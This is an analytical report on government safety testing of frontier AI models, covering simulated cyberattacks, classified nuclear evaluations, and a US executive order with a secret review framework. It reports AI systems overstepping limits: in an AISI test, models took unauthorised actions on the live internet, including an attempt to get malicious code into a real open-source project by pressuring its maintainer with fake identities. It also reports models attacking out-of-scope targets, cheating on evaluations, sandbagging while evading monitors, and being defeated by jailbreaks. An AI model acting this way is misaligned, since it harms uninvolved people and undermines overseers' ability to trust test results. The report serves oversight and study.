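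AISI asks for the developer's own test results, an explanation of the planned safeguards, and regular technical discussions with the people who know the model best. These can save weeks, since the developer may already know which prompts bring out the model's full ability. They also let AISI check the company's claims against AISI's own measurements. However, testers see only the documents the company chooses to provide. By July 2026 AISI was also testing some companies' internal monitors, the systems that track what models do inside the company. This gives AISI some information about the developer's defences as well as the model.

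Testers can fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples, to check whether somebody could train away its refusals. Fine-tuning may also expose an ability that ordinary questions miss, including one that the model is holding back. But it changes the model, so the results may apply to a version that a determined attacker could make and be little evidence of how the released version behaves.

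Testers could do the most if they held the model's weights. They could run the model without the company watching, repeat a test months later on exactly the same model, and examine the calculations inside it as it runs. AISI has a research programme on this last approach, called white box control. Outsiders can already do all of this with open-weight models, because anyone can download them. A leading developer has good reasons to refuse to share its weights, since they are probably the most valuable thing it owns and every extra copy could be stolen. A government that held them would need to protect them at least as well as the company does.

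### The joint tests of 2024 and the safeguards work of 2025

The American and British institutes published the results of two joint pre-deployment tests in late 2024, in both cases after the model had launched. The first, in November, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the testers gave it specialist biology software, it matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*. The testers also tried jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Publicly available ones defeated the safeguards most of the time.

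The second test, in December, covered OpenAI's o1. The testers compared it with an earlier OpenAI model, apparently GPT-4o, and found similar cybersecurity risks in both, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. o1 did worse on general reasoning and coding and about equally well in biology, and it had trouble using the tools the testers gave it. The trouble with tools matters for reading the scores, because a model that uses its tools badly does badly on an agent task even if it could otherwise do the work, and a developer may fix that problem a month later.

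By then, AISI had tested many more models than it had named. Raconteur counted two detailed published evaluations, plus results for 22 anonymised models that had faced 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards. More than 62,000 of those attempts, about one in 29, produced harmful behaviour, and every model's safeguards failed at least once. Anonymity presumably made companies more willing to take part, but customers could not tell which product was weakest.

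In 2025 the two institutes worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to repair safeguards as well as measure them. In September, OpenAI said CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined these flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of a user's session. OpenAI said it had fixed both flaws within one business day. AISI had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's protections against biological misuse.

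Anthropic similarly said that government testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any forbidden request, which disguised harmful conversations so that the company's filters missed them. It said it had responded by redesigning the structure of its safeguards, because patching that one attack would have left the underlying problem in place.

These are the clearest public cases of government testing leading to a repair. The evidence for the repairs comes mainly from the companies, which had a strong incentive to publicise a success, though AISI's own measurements offer some support. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture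 yet*, from December 2025. Every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, and several hours of expert work is not much of an obstacle to a hostile government.

CAISI's results are harder to find. NIST gave no findings from the 40-odd evaluations it announced in May 2026. But in July, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from a Chinese company, and concluded that it was less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

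### Simulated attacks in 2026

In April 2026 AISI published a test of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on the 7th. The main exercise was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In later testing Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

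Counting the steps makes this a better test than a simple pass or fail. If AISI had recorded only complete attacks, Opus 4.6 would have looked harmless, although it was getting halfway through. AISI had argued in 2024 for awarding partial marks so that a sudden success would not come as a surprise. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of AISI's separate expert-level hacking problems, which no model could solve before April 2025. The improvement was not limited to Anthropic's models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from end to end.

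Zero Energy was supposed to be much harder. AISI had expected no public model to solve it in 2026, according to Diario TI. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. A twelfth stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault.

The test conditions affect how alarming this is. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems from the start. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that the models therefore began "from a position of assumed compromise", though without login details.

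AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026). The findings do set a minimum for the models' ability inside this network, since a larger budget or a human helper could only improve it. But the router mistake removed part of the problem of breaking in from outside, so the findings don't set a minimum for what the models could do to a well-defended company that way. The comparison between models is probably more reliable than either reading of the findings, assuming GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start and still failed.

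Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reported. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Testing can help a government give this kind of advice even if the developer changes nothing.

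### A test that reached real people

In December 2025, AISI's review of two years of testing found only early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, and only in tightly controlled experiments. None of the models had done anything harmful spontaneously, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Seven months later, models in an AISI test targeted people outside the test.

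The test compared an old simulated network with a new one. AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the models live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over about a fifth of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

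In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI had deliberately left the internet open, so the models had not broken out of a locked environment. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. OpenAI (2026) explained that AISI had told the models which simulated networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. In other runs the model had everything it needed and still broke the rules, so the faulty prompt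 explains only part of the behaviour.

The agents started on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the 28th, and staff stopped everything within about an hour. AISI had no system for watching the models' actions as the test ran. OpenAI said it heard from AISI on 3 August, six days after the discovery and one day before both organisations published their accounts. AISI had also contacted GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and was arranging for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, to review the incident.

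Irregular, a private company that tests models for OpenAI, had a similar problem to AISI's. On 29 July it told OpenAI that a configuration mistake had connected one of its tests to the internet. The models treated the test as offline, and one of them broke into a real website whose address happened to match the fictional target's.

These incidents complicate the case for giving government testers deeper access. A model with its safeguards off is more dangerous than the public version, and the testers have to contain it. AISI noted that the configurations it had used were not commercially available, so in this respect the testing created a risk that ordinary customers could not have created. That does not make testing a mistake, since the same models would presumably have shown the same tendencies elsewhere eventually, perhaps unobserved. But an institute that inspects other organisations'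 safety needs to be inspected too.

AISI promised tighter network controls and live monitoring, and by the Zero Energy test it was running the models offline. Its checks before that test still missed the router mistake. The mistake gave the models an advantage in the simulation but did no damage outside it, because the models had no internet access.

### How independent is the measurement?

The developer decides which model to offer, which checkpoint to send and when access begins. It also controls how much of the model's reasoning testers can read and which safeguards they can turn off. The institute chooses the tasks, writes the instructions, sets the number of attempts and does the scoring. The results can therefore fairly be called independent, though the choice of what to test is less independent.

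AISI's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra shows why independent scoring is useful. OpenAI reported at the launch that in its own test GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. AISI tested both models and GPT-5.5 in a simulation with the cyber classifiers off, and watched for attacks on software outside the scope of the task. GPT-6 Astra now did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, completing such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs compared with 6.3 per cent, while GPT-5.5 completed none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

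Both sets of figures can be correct, because the two organisations tested different situations. GPT-6 Astra may respect a clearly stated target but still cause problems when the limits are vague. AISI checked this by rewriting the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, and the model still occasionally attacked others. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated.

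A reader who saw only OpenAI's figures would have thought the new model was simply better behaved. Socket pointed out that the launch announcement left out the outside findings, although OpenAI's longer system card described them. AISI published its account on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began.

Developers may soon have more say over how such tests run. After the July incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and how it agrees on the scope of a test with outsiders. This is reasonable, since its models had just interfered with other people's systems. But a company that approves each test's conditions could refuse those most likely to produce embarrassing results, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it refused out of caution or self-interest.

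Testers can do more to protect their independence, such as keeping their questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, will use exclusive data to grade models.

A model may notice that it is being tested, and no contract can prevent this. In April 2026 AISI placed an agent in an isolated environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do this might behave better than it would for a customer, or worse if it decides that nothing around it is real and nobody can get hurt. AISI named awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra results. It had the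 same difficulty with the July incident, where it could not be certain when the agents understood that their targets were real people.

Capability scores can also be too high or too low. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a model that reaches the answer by a route the testers didn't intend may look more skilled than it is. A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform without getting caught, could do so even under monitors designed to look for sandbagging. There is no public evidence that GPT-6 Astra has done this unprompted in a government test, but a successful attempt would look like an ordinary low score.

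## What is tested in classified settings, and by whom?

Testers need to know the correct answers to mark a model's answers. US law makes many of the correct answers about nuclear weapons secret, so an AI company cannot write or mark the hardest questions itself. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains America's nuclear weapons, has written and marked these questions for Anthropic's models since 2024. Government experts also test models on biology, chemistry and hacking, where less of the knowledge is secret. It is often unclear which of these tests were classified.

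### Why a developer cannot mark its own nuclear test

Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapons information belongs to a category called Restricted Data, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains is "born secret". It is classified from the moment it exists, whereas most official secrets become classified only when an official decides to classify them. The category covers more than advanced warheads, and the Department of Energy's guide to recognising such information includes a section on improvised nuclear devices and radiological weapons.

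Suppose a model suggests a change to a bomb design. A company engineer without a security clearance cannot look up whether the change would work, and a weapons physicist who knows the answer is not allowed to tell them. The company could therefore treat a confident but wrong answer as a serious danger, or dismiss an answer that is dangerous.

A developer can do much more of its own testing in biology, where a lot of the relevant knowledge is in published journals. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, included virology tasks it developed with three outside organisations. The model's system card has about a dozen pages on biology and one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risks.

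*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* points out that nuclear engineering requires not only knowledge but also materials that are mostly unavailable to the public. A model that leaked nuclear weapons secrets would probably be most useful to a government that already had the materials.

### NNSA's tests of Claude

NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in one. The company used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, which runs cloud computers for classified government work.

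Government test questions ordinarily pass through the developer's computers. Secret questions can't, so the developer has to put the model somewhere the government can use it securely, which may be slow. Anthropic had released Claude 3 Sonnet the month before NNSA began testing it. When Axios reported on the project that November, NNSA was testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been public since June. Both were real tests for dangerous knowledge, but they took place after the models were released.

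The Opus 4.6 system card gives an earlier start date for the formal partnership, February 2024. Anthropic wrote there that it ran no nuclear tests of its own and did not publish NNSA's results. To protect nuclear secrets, NNSA gave the company "only high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic did not say in that passage whether NNSA had tested Opus 4.6.

Anthropic concluded that its current models could not substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evidence it published was almost entirely about biological weapons. On nuclear weapons, readers have to trust that NNSA found nothing alarming and that Anthropic understood what NNSA told it.

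It is less clear whether NNSA's testing continued later in 2026. PBS reported that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. An agency can test a product without relying on it, but NNSA would still have to run Claude to test it. In July, the table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 listed chemical and biological evaluations but no nuclear ones. This is weak evidence that NNSA's testing stopped, because Anthropic may have reorganised the document around the weapons it tests for itself.

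### A filter built without the secrets

The main public product of this work is a classifier, announced by Anthropic in August 2025, that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. Anthropic knew how to build the classifier but not what it should catch, and NNSA could not explain what made certain questions dangerous, though it knew which ones were.

Anthropic says that after a year of testing Claude, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) wrote a list of indicators that tend to distinguish questions about weapons development from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from NNSA to generate several hundred artificial ones. It ran these through the classifier and sent the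 results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

The artificial prompts also suited Anthropic, which did not want to give its users' conversations to a national security agency. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that there were more than 300 prompts.

In this testing, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Together, these figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were concerning. If there were about 300 prompts, roughly 220 were concerning and only about 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

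Eighty harmless conversations are a small sample for judging false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless nuclear conversations would have a 45 per cent chance of flagging none of the 80. In real use, harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If 10 in 10,000 people who asked about nuclear subjects wanted a weapon, the same classifier would raise about 100 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones.

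Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a percentage of real Claude traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were being deliberately concerning and did not know it was running. This is good evidence that the classifier works on obvious cases, but it is harder to know how many subtle ones it misses, because NNSA had checked the classifier's labels only on artificial prompts.

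Heidy Khlaaf, who has a nuclear safety background and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the classifier as proof that it averted a danger, but it is less convincing as a reason not to test. A capable model might work out something sensitive from public physics, and only people who know the secrets could recognise it. NNSA could presumably settle the argument by publishing what Claude got right, but that would reveal the secrets.

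Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. The forum now has a group working on shared threat models, tests and safeguards for nuclear risks, described in its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*.

### Biology and chemistry

OpenAI's best-known safety project with a nuclear weapons laboratory was about biology, and much of it did not need to be secret. In 2024 the company and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of whether GPT-4o, which was already public, could help people with practical laboratory work. OpenAI said a new Los Alamos group for assessing AI risks would lead it. The study was to use what Los Alamos called "proxy tasks", safe procedures that need some of the same skills as dangerous ones.

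Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) described a study in which non-experts followed an AI model's guidance to engineer *E. coli* that produced insulin, and then purified the insulin. It reported that AI could raise novices' skills in complex experiments, for good or malicious purposes, but gave no figures for the size of the effect. Still, the study was a more realistic test than a written exam, because a person who can recite a procedure may be unable to carry it out.

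Success with a safe substitute such as insulin makes it more plausible that a model could help with something worse, but a tester who wants to know about a particular weapon eventually has to ask about that weapon. This may be part of the reason CAISI ran a one-week test of Claude Opus 4.6. With other US government partners, CAISI examined whether the model could give biology experts accurate procedures and useful ideas "in a national security context". Anthropic described the test in the system card but did not say whether it was classified or give the result, although it published figures for most of its own biology tests.

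There is even less public detail on chemistry. In February 2026 Anthropic ran no specific chemical tests of its own and relied on outside partners, whom it did not name in its passage on chemical risks. CAISI includes chemistry among its national security tests, along with biology and hacking. Its list, in a presentation NIST (2026) published in March, does not include nuclear weapons, so NNSA probably handles those separately.

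### Laboratories as customers

The national laboratories also use AI models for their own research, and companies often describe this work and the safety tests together. When Anthropic offered to help Energy Department scientists search 50 years of research, it mentioned the nuclear classifier as an earlier project with the department. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described the partnership with NNSA as a search for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments, which sounds more like preparing to use the model than checking it for danger.

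A laboratory can be very good at finding out whether a model is useful to scientists without learning much about whether it could help someone do harm, which is what a safety test measures. Most of the commitments in OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) are about research, including $4 million worth of access to its coding tool for about 2,000 researchers. More than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories had already tried OpenAI's models on problems in their own fields, and the company had put some of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that the NNSA laboratories share.

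One of the commitments could give laboratories access to unreleased models. OpenAI promised "trusted national-laboratory leaders" early access to selected models and features, so they could prepare the "workflows, evaluations, and infrastructure" needed to use them. In context, "evaluations" probably means checking whether a model is good enough for the laboratory's work, though it might cover tests for danger. OpenAI would choose which models to share and with whom.

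These relationships could still improve safety testing. A physicist who uses a model every day may notice an ability that a week of formal testing would miss. But the relationships also give the laboratories a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, which is awkward if a laboratory has to report problems with a company's model.

### The agencies behind CAISI and AISI

CAISI brings in agencies with secret knowledge through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which the US government set up in November 2024. The first members came from the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute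 Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The subjects ranged from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities.

NIST said in May 2026 that the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, but its March presentation had listed only six member organisations, including CAISI. Either the taskforce grew between March and May or NIST counted differently.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten laboratories, sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, the leader of its generative AI work, to the taskforce. In the laboratory's *PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce* (2024), Baweja described the taskforce as a chance to evaluate models "before they are deployed". This is the clearest statement from a laboratory that its experts expected to work on unreleased models.

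It is harder to find out what the taskforce has produced. NIST said in May that evaluators from across government regularly gave feedback through the taskforce, but did not describe the feedback or say whether any of the classified testing that the new agreements allow had taken place. According to the March presentation, one of the taskforce's goals is to send findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". That could mean warning the people who defend government networks, or telling agencies that break into foreign networks which model would help them most.

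Britain's AISI also has help from security agencies. In February 2025 the government said AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence. NCSC experts reviewed the Zero Energy simulation and helped AISI judge whether the network was hard enough to attack, but they did not need to handle OpenAI's models to do that.

CAISI has a memorandum with AISI, and the two have tested models together, but this cooperation would not by itself entitle AISI to NNSA's nuclear findings. American officials need separate legal authority to give Restricted Data to another country, even a close ally.

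### Who knows what after a classified test

Suppose NNSA finds that a new model can correctly explain one secret step in building a weapon. The cleared testers know their question, the model's answer and why it matters. They can discuss the finding with other officials who have the right clearance and need the information for their work.

Some of the developer's staff may also have clearances. A clearance doesn't entitle them to see everything, and Anthropic's description of NNSA's feedback suggests that few of its employees, if any, see the details. Any who did could not repeat them to uncleared colleagues or write them into the company's ordinary code, so the people who have to fix a problem may not be told what it is.

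The uncleared engineers might learn only that the model did worse than the last one in a broad area, along with some signs of a dangerous conversation. They can still block a wider range of questions than necessary, remove material on the subject from the next model's training data, or limit the model to approved customers. They can then send a new version back to NNSA and ask whether the result has improved. Anthropic built its classifier in much this way, by making a change and having NNSA check the labels.

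This is slow, and it also hinders people who have done nothing wrong. An engineer who doesn't know which fact is dangerous has to block the harmless ones around it, which may stop a student from getting help with nuclear engineering coursework. The company also cannot judge whether NNSA's standard is sensible. It will restrict its product needlessly if the testers are too cautious, and it will probably miss anything they have missed.

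Managers face the same problem when they decide whether to release a model. The Opus 4.6 system card describes a process in which Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, after considering all the evidence. On nuclear risks, they had NNSA's summary. They could delay a release based on that summary, but they would have to trust NNSA a great deal if the delay was expensive.

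The duty to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed covers intelligence activities, which may not include an Energy Department test of a commercial model. The case for telling them is stronger when the National Security Agency runs the test. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee oversees GCHQ, so it could ask about the role in a test of the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. But the AI Security Institute is not one of the three agencies the committee was set up to oversee.

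The public learns what the company or the government chooses to announce. For NNSA's testing of Claude, they have announced that the testing took place and how accurate the classifier is, but not how well any model did. Anthropic disclosed much more about one of its own biology tests of Opus 4.6, in which experts used the model to write procedures for reconstructing a difficult virus. The procedures contained an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic also disclosed that it had changed the level at which it would become concerned, from fewer than 4.5 errors to fewer than 1.8. The change made no difference to the verdict on Opus 4.6, but a future model would have to do considerably better to cause concern. Outsiders can argue about whether that change was justified, but they would have no way of knowing if NNSA made a similar one to its nuclear tests.

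## Who controls US testing, and who sees the results?

CAISI still tests unreleased models, but since June 2026 it has lost much of its say over what happens to the results. An executive order made the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as dangerously good at hacking, and White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Companies learn some of what the government finds about their own models, but Congress and the public have no guaranteed way to learn any of it.

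### What the order sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Most of it is about defending computer networks, but section 3 creates a system for reviewing models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to design the system. It lists the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only among those they had to consult, and does not mention CAISI itself.

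The departments first had to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack, and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". They must also maintain the benchmark, which the law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), takes to mean the tests will change as models improve. Cooley contrasts the benchmark with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting AI systems by risk are public. A company can use those criteria to work out roughly where its model falls, but in the US it has to ask. The US benchmark also tests only hacking, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model covered.

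The order then says that the Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting others in the Defense Department, the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The phrase could mean that the Director sets the threshold, decides which models are above it, or both. Hickok reads it as giving the Director the final decision on each model. The order includes no appeal, and its last section says that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under the order.

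Once a model is covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", the outside organisations that get a covered model before its wider release. The 30 days come before any of these partners has the model, so they may end well before the public launch. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still be within the terms of the order.

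The White House had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. That would have been very long for the industry. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a 90-day review of it would have had to start before GPT-6 Astra was released. Thirty days is still far more than the four days AISI spent testing GPT-6.2 Astra, and would leave time for most of the slower methods AISI has described.

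The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order's stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need covered models. A partner can use the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before criminals have an equally capable one. But a software company could also use it to get ahead of a competitor, and the order gives no criteria for choosing between these uses.

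The order makes the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure. These mostly protect the developer from the government. The requirement on use may matter most, because the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as helping to defend American ones, and a covered model is by definition good at hacking. The order doesn't say whether the agency may only test such a model or may also use it in its own operations.

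Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the detailed terms would require high-security storage for the models and detailed logs of who used them. If the government stored the models itself, it would have the weights, which developers rarely let anyone else hold. But the developer might instead keep its model in a secure cloud and give officials access, as Anthropic did for the nuclear tests.

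The order rules out compulsory licensing, and PBS quoted a statement, apparently from the administration, that "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". But the Mondaq analysis suggests that taking part in testing may be close to mandatory in practice, since a company that refuses could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

The week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration implemented the order. The story, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed people who said the officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CAISI continued testing models and working with other agencies, but out of public view.

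According to the story, CAISI's announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared in May because White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished the order. In the same week as the order, the White House also published a national security memorandum whose section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI. The omission does not take away any of CAISI's work, but it fits the rest of the pattern.

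Some administration officials thought the order had told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing, and they resented Cairncross's growing influence. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI and giving it more resources. The likely alternative was testing by another body, and analysts told the Journal that developers might worry about national security officials deeming their models risky and slowing their release. CAISI, by contrast, was a civilian agency that the companies had known since the Biden administration.

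CAISI was in a poor position to resist. Its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, had been in the job only days when the White House asked him to resign in April, and some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and the head of NIST has been acting director since. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

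Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the President could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but a larger budget would hardly make up for having to clear findings with politicians.

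The halt had an exception in July, when CAISI published its joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, but the White House could easily allow a report on a Chinese model that trailed its American rivals. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI's public reports had stopped, and on 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research. By then, more than three months had passed since officials finished the framework that the order called for, so a pause for implementing the order was becoming hard to distinguish from a permanent policy.

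### A framework for invited companies

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. But it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The order had told officials to design the framework "with AI developers". Yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen its details on 4 August, hours before a meeting to brief them, according to people who spoke to Semafor for *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

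At the meeting, officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event later in the month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Companies that were not invited had to decide whether to volunteer for a process whose terms they had not read.

Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the document published. The secrecy does give the big companies an advantage, but a small developer with no model near the threshold loses little by not knowing the terms. It would lose more if it wanted to become a trusted partner, because it could not find out how to apply.

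Axios reported that the reviews will involve various administration officials rather than one agency. This might stop a single official from blocking a company out of spite, but it also makes it harder to know whom to blame for a bad decision. Axios also said it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The White House later asked for new models to be kept from the UK's AISI until the US had reviewed them, which suggests that even a close ally did not automatically qualify.

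At first the government did not claim that the whole framework was secret. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out. A White House spokesperson argued that this did not mean officials would broadcast it "to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Most unclassified government paperwork is not broadcast either, but this document sets out how companies are supposed to deal with the government.

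### The records lawsuit

In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury Departments. Allen (2026) sets out the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them, without legislation behind it or oversight from Congress.

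The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the administration said that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure.

The government had to supply an index describing each record it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site, summarises the index. The framework, called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Seven pages leave little room to cover access, storage, staff vetting, trade secrets and the choice of partners, so officials probably settle much of this case by case.

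Another 28 of the records are emails to AI developers, plus one letter from the Commerce Department, identifying the trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release. They run from 25 June to 17 September, an average of more than two a week. The first dates from five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were already treating at least one model as covered and clearing partners to receive it while they were still writing the rules.

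The index also suggests who cleared the partners. The government says it drew them from confidential customer lists sent to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Hickok had warned that an intelligence agency would help decide which organisations get the most capable models first. The NSA does control the first step, since partners are chosen only for covered models. After that, a White House office seems to have had at least as large a role, which might worry people more because its staff work directly for the President. However, the NSA was not a defendant and may have its own records.

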